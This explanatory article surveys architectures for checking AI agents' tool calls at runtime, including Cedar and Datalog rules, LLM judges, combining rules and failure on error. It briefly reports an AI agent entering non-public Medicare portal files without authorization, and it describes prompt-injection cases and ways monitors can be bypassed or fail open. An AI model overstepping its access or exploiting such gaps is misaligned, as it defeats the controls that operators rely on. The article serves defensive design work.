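# Architectures for runtime policy enforcement on AI agent actions

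## What does it mean to check an agent's actions while it runs?

Runtime policy enforcement means checking each action an AI agent proposes against a set of rules before the action takes effect, and blocking the ones that break the rules. An AI agent is a system in which a language model receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out in steps, choosing at each step whether to query a database, send an email, pay a bill or use some other tool. The checking software sits between the model and those tools. Broadly, engineers build it either as one component that holds every rule and returns every decision, or as a set of small components that each check one concern, with a rule that combines their results into one decision.

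In 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal without authorization, though no patient records were found (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files*, 2026). *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists this as one of several cases in which agents entered real third-party systems during training or evaluation.

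### One payment, from proposal to effect

Consider a purchasing agent that buys office supplies for a company. It can search a catalog, read company files, send email and pay invoices. The company wants four conditions to hold at all times:

1. No purchase above $100 goes through without approval.
2. Spending never exceeds $250 in a day.
3. Payments go only to approved suppliers.
4. Nothing from a confidential file reaches an outside address.

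Both dollar limits come from *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026); the third and fourth conditions are invented examples. All four are safety invariants, conditions that must hold at every moment of every run.

Suppose the agent has found printer toner for $90. To buy it, the language model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a payment tool and specifies the supplier, account number and amount. At this point the tool call is only text. A surrounding program, the harness, reads it, attaches the credential the payment service requires and sends the request. The payment service checks the credential, moves the money and returns a receipt. The harness then adds the receipt to the model's input for its next step.

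An enforcement point is a place on this path where software intercepts the action and can stop it. The most common one is just before the harness sends the request. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, requires the harness to call it before each tool runs and again when the result comes back. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate program between the agent and the outside service. The program translates each request into terms that the rules can use (who is acting, which operation, on which resource) and then permits it, denies it or holds it for a decision from outside. It can also remove records or fields from the response before the model reads them. Filtering the response matters for the fourth condition, because the model cannot leak a confidential passage into a later email if it never received that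 passage.

The payment service also checks the credential, but this enforces only the limits set by the credential itself. Millstone and colleagues point out that a service can accept a request as valid even if it is unrelated to the agent's task. At the other end of the path, some designers intercept actions in the operating system. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where data enters and leaves the machine, because a monitor at the tool level detects only the actions that an agent declares. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes the effects, and applies the changes to the real file system only if the policy permits them.

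All of these designs act before an action takes effect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "candidate action" for one that the system is about to execute and that a monitor can still block. Most of the literature uses "monitor" in this sense, but Kurady and colleagues reserve it for an observer that does not alter the execution and use "gate" for a step that can redirect it. An observer that detects a bad payment a minute after it is made may still be useful, but it does not enforce the policy.

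Designers disagree about what the agent should learn from a denial. *Sapien* adds the active policy to the agent's context so that the model can plan calls that comply, and its designers hope that a denial will also return a misled agent to the user's original task. Millstone and colleagues report only that the call failed, without naming the rule or giving a reason. Telling an agent that $70 remains of the day's limit helps it finish its shopping, but helps an attacker who is steering the agent just as much. *Kairos* requires the system to at least tell the agent that a call was refused, because otherwise the agent would carry on as if the payment had gone through.

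### Why an instruction in the prompt does not enforce anything

The company could write its four conditions into the agent's prompt, the standing text that the model reads before it starts work. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) includes prompts among the layers that every organization should keep, because an agent with a written rule against an action is statistically less likely to take it. However, a prompt cannot block the action if the model attempts it anyway.

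The weakness is that the same model interprets the task, reads the invoices, picks the next step and checks whether that step breaks the rules. If it misreads an invoice, it may misjudge the rule for the same reason. It can also be the target of a prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling the agent to send the supplier contracts to a new address. The model receives both that line and the company's rules as text, and has no dependable way of ranking one above the other. Millstone and colleagues add that a model's refusal in words does not reliably predict whether it will refrain from the forbidden tool call.

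A team at Redpanda tested the company's own system on a benchmark the team built, which uses mock versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. In the main comparison, agents with prompts but no boundary let protected data into the model's context or the final answer, or completed a forbidden action, in 57.6% of trials. Because Redpanda makes the system under test and the benchmark includes deliberate attacks, the figure is a poor guide to how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use. It is still evidence against relying on a prompt alone where someone has a reason to attack.

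Moving the rules out of the prompt and into code helps only if the agent can't change or bypass that code. Many agent frameworks run their checks inside the agent's own process, and Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to write code could in principle bypass them. Another option is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the proposed action and decides whether to allow it. The judge is separate from the agent, but Sistla and colleagues object that it is still probabilistic and vulnerable to prompt injection. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor treats the agent as a black box that may attempt anything, so its decision on a forbidden email is the same whether the email came from an attack, a misunderstanding or bad luck.

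### The reference monitor

The idea is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's need to let people with different security clearances share one computer. Some of these users could write and run their own programs, so keeping outsiders out was not enough. The study assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access.

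Its answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements. The monitor must always be invoked, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. It must be tamper-proof, because it guarantees nothing if a user can alter it. It must also be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

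Anderson showed how a real system failed to check every access. On a Honeywell machine of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. Nor could the operating system be verified as the checking mechanism itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely.

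The agent takes the place of the malicious user, and the requirements are nearly the same. The first fails if a purchasing agent can bypass the check by opening a command line and contacting the payment service directly. The second fails if the agent can approve its own $400 order. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorizing agents' tool calls, forbids this. The agent may request execution, but it may not change the policy, alter stored values or issue approvals.

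Smallness is harder to judge, because the part that decides can be small but rely on a lot of other software for its facts. Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy language in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by machine, which allowed them to prove properties of the policies themselves. But they must also trust the operating system's kernel, the software that traces commands, the network proxy and the code that infers what a command did. If the facts are wrong, a correct decision based on them can still release a payment that should have been stopped.

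### Policies, verdicts and memory

Anderson's table can record that the purchasing agent may pay a certain supplier, but it has no natural place for how much the agent may pay or how much it has already paid that day. A company needs a policy for that, meaning a set of rules that specify which actions an agent may take and under what conditions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds that a machine must be able to evaluate the rules, and that the same input must always produce the same decision under the same version of the policy. The policy is distinct from the invariants it serves, so if nobody writes a rule for the fourth condition, even a flawless monitor will let the confidential file out. *Agenra* lists the missing rule among the things a monitor cannot enforce.

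A check returns a verdict of allow, deny, escalate to a human, or not applicable. Verdicts can conflict, as when a $90 payment to an unknown supplier satisfies the rule on amounts but breaks the rule on suppliers. Deny-overrides is one way to resolve such conflicts, and it is common where safety comes first. As Palumbo and colleagues describe it, the monitor blocks the action if any rule denies it, allows it if no rule denies it and at least one permits it, and otherwise applies a default. The default deserves as much thought as the rules because it governs every situation the rule writers did not foresee.

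A check can also error, time out or lack data it needs, for example because the supplier list is offline. A system that fails closed denies the action in these cases. The design by Millstone and colleagues denies an action if it cannot establish the agent's identity, load the policy or evaluate it, and denies a held request if nobody answers before it expires. The drawback is that an outage of the supplier list stops all purchases, including legitimate ones.

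The four conditions also differ in how much history a check needs. A per-action check judges one action without the rest of the trace, the ordered record of everything the agent did in one run. It can handle the first and third conditions if it has access to the approval records and the supplier list. The second and fourth need a stateful check, which also uses stored facts about earlier actions, because a $90 payment doesn't show what the agent spent that morning.

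*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a definition that covers such checks. A monitor consists of an initial state, a function that decides on a tool call given the current state, and a function that updates the state after each step of the agent. For the daily limit, the state is a running total s, which starts each day at zero. The check allows a payment of x dollars if s + x ≤ 250, and after an allowed payment the total becomes s + x. After two $90 purchases the total is $180, and the check denies a third because it would bring the total to $270.

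The state for the fourth condition is a set of labels on files. Sistla and colleagues describe an agent that uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory into that report, and then issues exactly the same upload command again. Their monitor allows the first upload and denies the second, because copying the inventory changed the report's label from public to sensitive.

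The formula does not specify when a payment counts as spent in the running total. *Agenra* counts an attempt against its quota as soon as the monitor admits it, even if the tool then fails. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, first reserves the amount, turns the reservation into a debit when the payment's signature comes back, and releases it only if signing does not complete. Agenra's method can use up the quota on purchases that never happened. AESP's is more lenient, but it depends on a reliable report of whether signing finished.

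### One engine or several evaluators

Both designs can implement all four conditions. A single engine, sometimes called a monolithic policy engine, evaluates the whole policy and returns the decision. In a composition, each evaluator checks one concern and returns its own verdict, and a combining rule produces the decision. For example, finance might own the evaluator that keeps the running total, procurement the one that checks the supplier list, and security the one that tracks confidential files. The designs differ on four questions.

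| Question | Single engine | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| What do engineers test as a unit? | The whole policy, running in the engine | Each evaluator alone, then the combining rule |
| Who holds the state? | The engine, in one store | Each evaluator its own, or a store they share |
| Who writes the rules? | Usually one team, in one language | Often a different owner for each evaluator |
| How do verdicts combine? | Inside the engine, as part of the policy language | In a separate rule outside the evaluators |

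These are the ends of a range, and a system can sit near different ends on different questions. *AESP* runs eight small checks in a fixed order, including a limit per transaction and a list of permitted addresses. Each check is as narrow as any evaluator, but they all run inside one engine. Palumbo and colleagues' policy is likewise a set of separate rules that a single program evaluates together.

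Different parties can write the rules that a single engine enforces. Millstone and colleagues let the owner of a data source set the most that any agent may do, while the builder of a particular agent can add rules that only narrow those permissions. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules in the operating system, has the agent itself write some of them, provided they cannot weaken rules from a higher authority.

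Complete enforcement engines can also be combined. *ConfGuard* (2026) guards agents that plan machinery maintenance by testing whether the values in a tool call are physically consistent with a model of the machine. *ConfGuard* proposes running this check alongside a different kind of monitor, which judges a tool call by where its values came from and which tools may receive them.

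## How does a single policy engine decide on an action?

When the purchasing agent tries to pay $90 for toner, the policy engine receives a tool name and a few arguments. The engine turns these into typed facts: the operation is a payment, the amount is the number 90, the money goes to account 4471, and the caller is the purchasing agent. It then picks out the rules that apply to payments, looks up any stored facts they need, such as the day's spending so far, and reaches a verdict. The types matter because "1000" comes before "250" when sorted as text, so an engine that compared strings would treat a $1,000 payment as under a $250 limit.

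Some facts come from outside the tool call. The single-engine monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues gathers facts about the action, who is acting, and earlier events that may have influenced the action. It takes the identity from a credential that it validates, so the agent can't impersonate someone else by putting another name in its request.

Palumbo and colleagues' engine treats anything it cannot derive as false, so its rules cannot compensate for a missing fact. If nobody recorded the approval for a $400 order, the engine blocks the order, which is the safe outcome. But the engine also lets a confidential price list go out by email if nobody labeled it confidential.

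Engines differ mainly in how people write the rules and in how much the engine remembers between calls.

### Rules without memory

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules, in AgentCore Policy. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers store their rules in a policy engine and attach the engine to a gateway. The gateway intercepts traffic between agents and tools, and the engine evaluates each request.

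A Cedar rule has three parts, which AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out. The effect is either permit or forbid. The scope names who is acting, which operation they want and on which resource. The condition can test the arguments of the tool call and the attributes in the user's login token, which Cedar calls tags. The company's third condition (approved suppliers only) and first condition (no purchase above $100 without approval) might look like this, with the long resource names shortened:

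```
permit(
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource
) when {
  ["4471", "8820"].contains(context.input.account)
};

forbid(
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.amount > 100
} unless {
  principal.hasTag("approved_invoice") &&
  principal.getTag("approved_invoice") == context.input.invoice
};
```

Cedar combines its rules by deny-overrides, which means a matching forbid rule overrides any matching permit rule. If no rule matches, Cedar denies the action. The $90 toner payment to account 4471 matches only the permit rule, so Cedar allows it. A $400 order to the same account without approval matches both rules, so Cedar denies it. A $90 payment to an unknown account matches neither rule, so Cedar denies it by default.

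Rule writers must decide which facts to trust. The agent supplies both the supplier's name and the account number, but the account number determines where the money goes, so the permit rule checks that. If a rule checked for an argument such as "approved = true", the agent could approve its own order. The forbid rule above instead checks for the invoice number in the login token. This assumes that an approval service issues the token after a manager has agreed.

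Even a short rule can differ from its written description. An AWS example describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the rule tests whether the amount is below 500, so it denies a refund of exactly $500.

The Cedar policy language is deliberately limited. As HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains, it has no loops, the order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and a rule cannot open a file or contact another machine. Evaluation is therefore quick, and a company can safely run rules written by people it doesn't trust.

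Cedar also keeps no record of past requests, so it cannot enforce the company's second condition, the $250 daily limit, on its own. A third $90 payment to account 4471 differs from the first only in its invoice number, so the same rules produce the same decision. Cedar can enforce the limit if another component keeps the running total and adds it to the request. A forbid rule can then test whether `context.spent_today + context.input.amount > 250`. That component has to be as trustworthy as the engine. If the total is instead passed as one of the tool's ordinary arguments, the agent can set it to zero.

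Microsoft took a similar approach in its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of seven packages released in April 2026. Its policy engine is stateless and accepts rules in Cedar, in Rego (another policy language) or in YAML, a plain format for settings. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* gives a reported latency below 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of decisions. A stateless engine is also easy to run in many copies, because the copies have no totals to synchronize. The toolkit keeps its memory in other packages, one of which gives agents a trust score from 0 to 1,000. Besides fixed rules, the policy engine includes a classifier that tries to recognize when somebody has diverted an agent from its goal.

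### A graph of what influenced what

To enforce the fourth condition, that nothing from a confidential file reaches an outside address, the engine needs a record of where an email's content may have come from; a running total would not help. FORGE, the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues (first released as PCAS), stores this record as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge leads from an event to any later event that may depend on it. The rules are written in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules originally developed for querying databases.

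The main example blocks an email if it goes to an outside recipient, untrusted material may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data:

```
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The two rules that mention DependsOn pass a label from one event to the next, over any number of steps.

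In the example, a user asks an agent to summarize a document from a vendor, and the document contains a planted instruction to send out internal data. The events are labeled v0 to v6. The document's text arrives as v3 and counts as untrusted input. The agent then opens an internal file, whose contents arrive as v5 and count as sensitive. At v6 the agent tries to email an outside address. Both texts were in the model's input when it wrote the email, so v6 depends on v3 and v5. The engine derives Tainted(v6) from Tainted(v3), and HasSecret(v6) from HasSecret(v5). All three conditions in the first rule hold for v6, so the engine derives Deny(v6) and FORGE never releases the email. If the agent had not opened the internal file, the engine could not have derived HasSecret(v6), and this rule would not have blocked the email.

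This rule is narrower than the company's fourth condition. It doesn't match if the agent emails a confidential price list to an outsider by mistake, with no untrusted material in its input. Deleting Tainted(a) from the first line would cover that case, but it would also stop a lot of harmless mail, because FORGE assumes that whatever a model writes depends on everything in the message history it received. Once the agent has read a confidential file, every later email it writes with that file in its history, even a thank-you note, counts as carrying a secret.

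A rule could add up the earlier payments in the graph to enforce the daily limit, but FORGE evaluates each call against the graph of only one session, and the limit covers the whole day. FORGE also waits only for events that the proposed action may depend on, so the sum could miss a payment that another agent makes at the same moment. Keeping the total in a separate store and supplying it to FORGE as a fact would be safer, and the design allows this.

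Palumbo and colleagues evaluated their own system, FORGE, on several tasks. The agents without FORGE also had a defense. They had the rules in their prompt, except on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, where they saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

| Test | What it counts | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
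| Summarizing a document with a planted instruction | Trials in which secrets leaked | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Drug-safety research by several agents, 15 trials | Database accesses without approval | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer service | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo, under attack | Attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo, no attack | Tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

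On the airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action, the success rate was 31.1 percentage points higher than without FORGE, apparently because a blocked agent receives the reason for the denial and tries again within the rules. The effect varied by model. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

FORGE did less well on AgentDojo, where it prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Much of this loss depends on the policy. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a stricter policy on the same engine, which forbids any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. Successful attacks fell a little further, to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its tasks. With a much simpler defense, in which a language model picks the permitted tools based on the user's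 request, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4% of its tasks. Whether FORGE is worth the reduction in completed tasks depends on how much damage one successful attack can do.

With 32 agents running at once, the engine's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the server. Agents lose more time retrying, and in the drug-safety test the average run lengthened from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

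### An automaton for each task

FORGE needs a policy fixed before the agent starts. *Sapien* argues that no fixed policy suits a general-purpose assistant, because sending money is appropriate when the user has asked for a refund but not when they have only asked for a summary of their inbox. In *Sapien*, a language model writes a new policy for each task. The model reads only the user's request and the tool documentation, so an instruction planted in an email cannot reach it. Ordinary software then enforces the policy on every tool call.

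A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls. If the user asks the purchasing agent to find toner and buy it at the quoted price, the policy might be:

```
search_catalog* . read_quote@q . pay_invoice(
    account = PREDICATE(account_in_q),
    amount  = PREDICATE(total_in_q))
```

A dot means "then", an asterisk means "any number of times", and `@q` stores the arguments and result of a call under the name q. Each predicate is a short piece of code that returns true or false.

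Sapien compiles this expression into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. In the starting state, the agent may search the catalog any number of times or read a quote, but Sapien denies any payment. Reading the quote moves the automaton to a new state and stores the account number and the price. The agent may now make one payment, if its account number and amount match the stored values. The payment moves the automaton to its final state, where Sapien denies any further payment. In more complicated policies, a call can fit the expression at several points, so Sapien tracks every possible position along with its stored values and denies a call only if no position permits it.

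Some conditions are hard to write as code, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. For these, a policy can call an LLM judge to answer a yes-or-no question about the specific values involved. Part of a policy can also be left blank and filled in later. If the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, Sapien fills in that part after the agent has fetched the list, so anyone who can edit the list has some influence over what the agent may do.

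Across four models, agents under Sapien stayed within a few percent of the task success of unconstrained agents. Sapien's security analysis assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy would still permit the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools. These figures aren't comparable with FORGE's 0.9%, which comes from attacks on a working model. Such a model sometimes ignores a planted instruction, and those failed attacks improve FORGE's result, whereas Sapien's figures count only attacks that the policy rules out.

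Sapien's policies express what the user wants, which may differ from what the company permits. If an employee asks for a $400 chair, the resulting policy would not stop the payment. Sapien's designers suggest a separate confirmation step for high-stakes actions. A vague request also produces a loose policy. Sapien alone would not enforce the daily limit, because each policy governs a single task. Three tasks with one $90 payment each would comply with their policies but spend $270 in total. The toner policy is also vulnerable to an attacker who can alter the quote and put another account number in it, so the company would still need its list of approved suppliers.

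### A language model as the engine

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, let administrators write rules in plain English. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a language model interprets these rules at decision time, without translating them into a policy language.

The enforcement point is a gateway between the agent and its model. When the model proposes a tool call, the gateway looks up the rules for that agent and sends them to the judge with the proposed call, the user's request, the conversation so far and the list of available tools. The judge checks whether the call fits the user's request and whether it complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, the agent receives a denial message in place of the tool call.

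*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one policy keeps quarterly results inside the company until the earnings release. The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document containing hidden text with an instruction to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. A Cedar rule that lets the agent delete drafts would have permitted it, since its arguments look like those of any other deletion. A judge that reads the conversation can distinguish a deletion the user requested from one the user didn't, even if no one anticipated the case.

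Deepti Sehrawat, a Google software engineer quoted by Pogorelec, warns that the judge's verdicts "may vary" because they come from an LLM, which is probabilistic. She recommends that customers review the verdicts in a trial mode before enforcing them and use the feature alongside other controls. Google's plain-English rules would not count as policies under the strict definition, which requires the same input to always produce the same decision.

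The judge also depends on the conversation for its facts. Sehrawat advises customers to put any fact that a policy relies on, such as the date of the earnings release, into the agent's standing instructions. Relying on the conversation is a serious limitation for approvals. In an example from Google Cloud's guide to best practices, a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. A user writes that a vice president has reviewed the plan and approved $50,000, and the judge allows the campaign based on this statement. The example includes no check with the vice president, so an employee who typed the same sentence without asking anyone would presumably get the same verdict.

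Google's documentation also recommends plain-English rules for dollar limits, and in one example the judge stops an $89 refund because the limit is $75. This seems a poor use of a language model. Ordinary software compares two numbers almost instantly and gives the same answer every time, whereas the judge used 1,859 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) to check one refund in a sample log from Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes another Google design, in which a customer-service agent's gateway can block a $10,000 refund on a $149 order with deterministic checks outside the model.

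One engine can use both methods. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows how a rule in AgentCore can call a content filter, receive a score from 0 to 1 and compare it with a threshold. FORGE's rules can call classifiers too. The model's output is then one of several inputs to the decision, and a separate rule that forbids payments to unknown accounts still applies whatever the score.

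### Arguments for and against one engine

With a single engine, people can examine the whole policy in one place and use software to check it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers can describe a rule in English, and the product drafts it in Cedar and uses automated reasoning to flag drafts that permit too much, permit too little or contain a condition that can never be true. Palumbo and colleagues can search a Datalog policy for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment, although the search isn't always complete for recursive rules. This analysis covers the rules but not the facts they depend on, so a consistent policy still lets an agent send money to the wrong place if the supplier list is out of date. An LLM judge can't be analyzed this way, so its users have to rely on testing.

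Shared state is a better argument for a single engine, at least if the engine keeps state. FORGE's rule blocks an email to an outsider only if the email is both tainted and secret-bearing. Two separate evaluators, one tracking untrusted input and the other tracking secrets, could not reproduce this rule under deny-overrides if each could return only allow or deny. The first would have to either deny every tainted email to an outsider, including the harmless ones, or allow them all and rely on the second, which would face the same choice about secrets. A single engine has both labels and can require both before it blocks an email. Separate evaluators can do the same if they share a store of labels, but then engineers can no longer test each of them entirely on its own.

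A single engine also means the company applies only one version of the policy at a time. If the limit rises from $100 to $150 on Tuesday, every payment on Wednesday falls under the new limit, because no second component is still applying the old one. However, decisions can change even when the policy version doesn't. The supplier list can change without a new version of the rules, and so can the model if the engine uses an LLM judge. Help Net Security notes that model updates can alter how a model responds to the same instructions.

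The main objection is that one defect can affect every decision. Suppose the company's engine misreads dollars as cents. A $400 order becomes a $4 order, which needs no approval and adds only $4 to the daily total, so one mistake makes two of the company's four conditions unreliable. Defenders of the single engine can answer that one component is easier to test thoroughly than ten. Palumbo and colleagues note that Cedar's evaluation algorithm is formally verified, and Microsoft's toolkit ships with more than 9,500 tests across its packages. This answer is strong for the part that evaluates rules but weaker for the code that turns a company's own invoices into facts, which the vendor has probably never seen. Splitting the engine into evaluators would not fix the defect either if they all took the amount from the same faulty code.

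A change to one rule can also alter the effect of another. AWS emphasizes that Cedar evaluates each rule independently, but the decision depends on all the rules together. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an insurer that wants to keep policyholders from accessing a summary of all claims. Because Cedar denies by default, the insurer first adds a rule that permits every authenticated user to use every tool, then adds one that forbids policyholders to use the summary tool. If somebody added the same blanket permission to the purchasing company's rules, Cedar would allow a $90 payment to an unknown account, because the payment would match the new permission and no forbid rule. The third condition would no longer be enforced, even though nobody had changed the rule that expressed it.

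Engineers can fix this in Cedar by writing each condition that must always hold as a forbid rule, which no permit rule can override. Here the company would forbid any payment unless the account is on its list. Datalog requires more care because rules build on each other. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' examples, the policy denies a protected call if there is no approval. If an engineer adds a rule that counts a manager's email as approval, that denial no longer applies when such an email exists. Anyone can still find the dependency by searching the policy for rules that mention approval.

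Nobody can trace such effects in advance with an LLM judge. Google Cloud advises administrators to avoid rules that contradict each other, such as different dollar limits for an agent and one of its tools, and lists conflicting rules among the likely causes of wrong denials. Administrators can test a change in dry run mode, where the judge logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. This gives weaker assurance than replaying a month of recorded payments through a new set of Cedar rules, which would show exactly which decisions change, because the judge's verdict on the same payment may differ next time.

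## How do several small evaluators reach one decision?

A composition of evaluators has to define what each evaluator receives, when it runs, and how the verdicts combine, all of which a single engine handles internally. Suppose the purchasing company uses a separate evaluator to check each of its four conditions: the amount, the daily total, the supplier and the data.

Engineers can run the evaluators in sequence, as *AESP* does with its eight checks, and stop at the first denial. Fast checks can go first, so that a slow LLM judge reads only the requests that pass them. However, the record contains only the first reason for denial, and an evaluator that stores data between requests may have to reverse an update. If the daily-total check adds $90 to its total and the data check then denies the payment, the $90 has to be subtracted, or the agent loses part of its allowance to a purchase that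 never happened.

In a parallel arrangement, every evaluator receives the same request at once. The wait is only as long as the slowest check, and the record contains every verdict. This is safe only if no evaluator changes something that another one reads. Cedar's rules meet that condition. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that a Cedar rule cannot change the application's state, so software can evaluate many rules in parallel, and that AWS has proved their order never affects the decision.

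Tiers suit a company in which some rule writers have more authority than others. For example, the owner of a data source might set limits that an agent's builder can only tighten. An allow from the lower tier can't restore permission that the upper tier withheld. Within each tier, the evaluators can run in sequence or in parallel.

### Combining rules

The usual combining rules come from XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a standard for access control in ordinary software. Version 1.0 of the specification, from the standards body OASIS (2002), already had sections on combining rules and policies. A check in XACML returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate, which covers errors. XACML has no separate verdict for escalating to a human.

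Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list four standard combining rules. One is deny-overrides, the rule that Cedar uses. Permit-overrides gives priority to a permit instead. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, a software vendor's documentation, sets it out in steps:

1. If any check permits the action, the result is Permit.
2. Otherwise, if any check is Indeterminate, the result is Indeterminate.
3. Otherwise, if any check denies the action, the result is Deny.
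4. Otherwise, the result is NotApplicable.

First-applicable goes through the checks in a fixed order and returns the verdict of the first one that applies. The fourth rule, only-one-applicable, is for cases where exactly one policy should apply to each request.

Permit-overrides would be a poor choice for the purchasing company's final decision. If the agent tried to place an unapproved $400 order with a listed supplier, the amount check would deny it, but the supplier check would allow it and override the denial. Permit-overrides is more useful for combining a small group of checks within a larger set. The company could split the amount check into two evaluators, one that denies every purchase above $100 and one that allows any purchase a manager has approved, and combine them by permit-overrides. It would then use deny-overrides to combine that result with the verdicts on the supplier,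 the daily total and the data. A manager's approval could then lift the $100 limit, but it couldn't make an unknown supplier acceptable.

### When a check returns an error

Suppose the agent has spent $180 today and proposes another $90 payment, which would exceed the $250 limit. The supplier and data checks allow the payment. The amount check doesn't apply because $90 is below $100, and the daily-total check errors because its database is offline. The table shows the decision both when the composition ignores the error and when the daily-total check fails closed by returning a deny.

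| Combining rule | Error skipped | Check fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Allow | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | Allow | Allow |
| First-applicable, supplier check first | Allow | Allow |
| First-applicable, daily-total check first | Allow | Deny |

Skipping the error lets the payment through under every rule. Having the evaluator fail closed, so that an error becomes a deny, doesn't guarantee that the whole system fails closed, because the combining rule may not act on that deny. Under permit-overrides, the allow from the supplier check overrides the deny. Under first-applicable, if the supplier check comes first, the system never reaches the daily-total check.

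The name of a combining rule also doesn't fully determine how it treats errors. The XACML standard published by ITU (2013), the United Nations telecommunications agency, includes both "deny-overrides" and "legacy deny-overrides", along with an extended set of Indeterminate values. Engineers who connect two products that both use deny-overrides should test what each does when a check produces an error.

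According to Cedar's documentation, Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation, whether it is a permit or a forbid rule. The earlier forbid rule enforces the daily limit by testing whether `context.spent_today + context.input.amount > 250`. If the component that supplies the running total fails and `spent_today` is missing, the test produces an error, Cedar skips the forbid rule, and the permit rule for account 4471 lets the payment through. Cedar's source code has no other mode for handling errors, although according to a comment in the code, the developers debated others.

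The documentation's reason for this choice is that, if any error led to a denial, an application that worked well with 100 rules could start denying every request because of a mistake in the 101st. That is a real risk for a rule that applies to everything. But Cedar evaluates a rule's conditions only after the request has matched the rule's scope, and the scope test cannot error. With denial on error, a faulty rule about payments would therefore block payments but not catalog searches, which is usually the better way to fail for an agent that handles money.

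Cedar users can get this behavior in two ways. Cedar's response lists the rules that errored, so the enforcement point can deny the action whenever the list isn't empty. Alternatively, the rule writer can make the forbid rule apply unless the total is both present and low enough:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource
) unless {
  context has spent_today &&
  context.spent_today + context.input.amount <= 250
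};
```

If the total is missing, `context has spent_today` is false and Cedar never evaluates the second line of the condition. The exception doesn't apply, so the rule forbids the payment. Putting the limit in the permit rule would also block a payment with no total, because Cedar would skip that rule and deny by default. But any other permit rule that matched the payment could then allow it regardless of the limit.

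*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) allows a tool call only if it has a permit, meets every requirement that applies and matches no forbid rule, and if all the relevant checks finish without error.

### Scores instead of vetoes

Under deny-overrides, every evaluator has a veto. Evaluators can instead return a number for how worrying the action is, and the combining rule can add up these numbers. *Policies on Paths*, by Kaptein and colleagues, proposes such a scheme but reports no experiments. Kaptein works at Eindhoven University of Technology and at Kyvvu, a company developing an engine of this kind.

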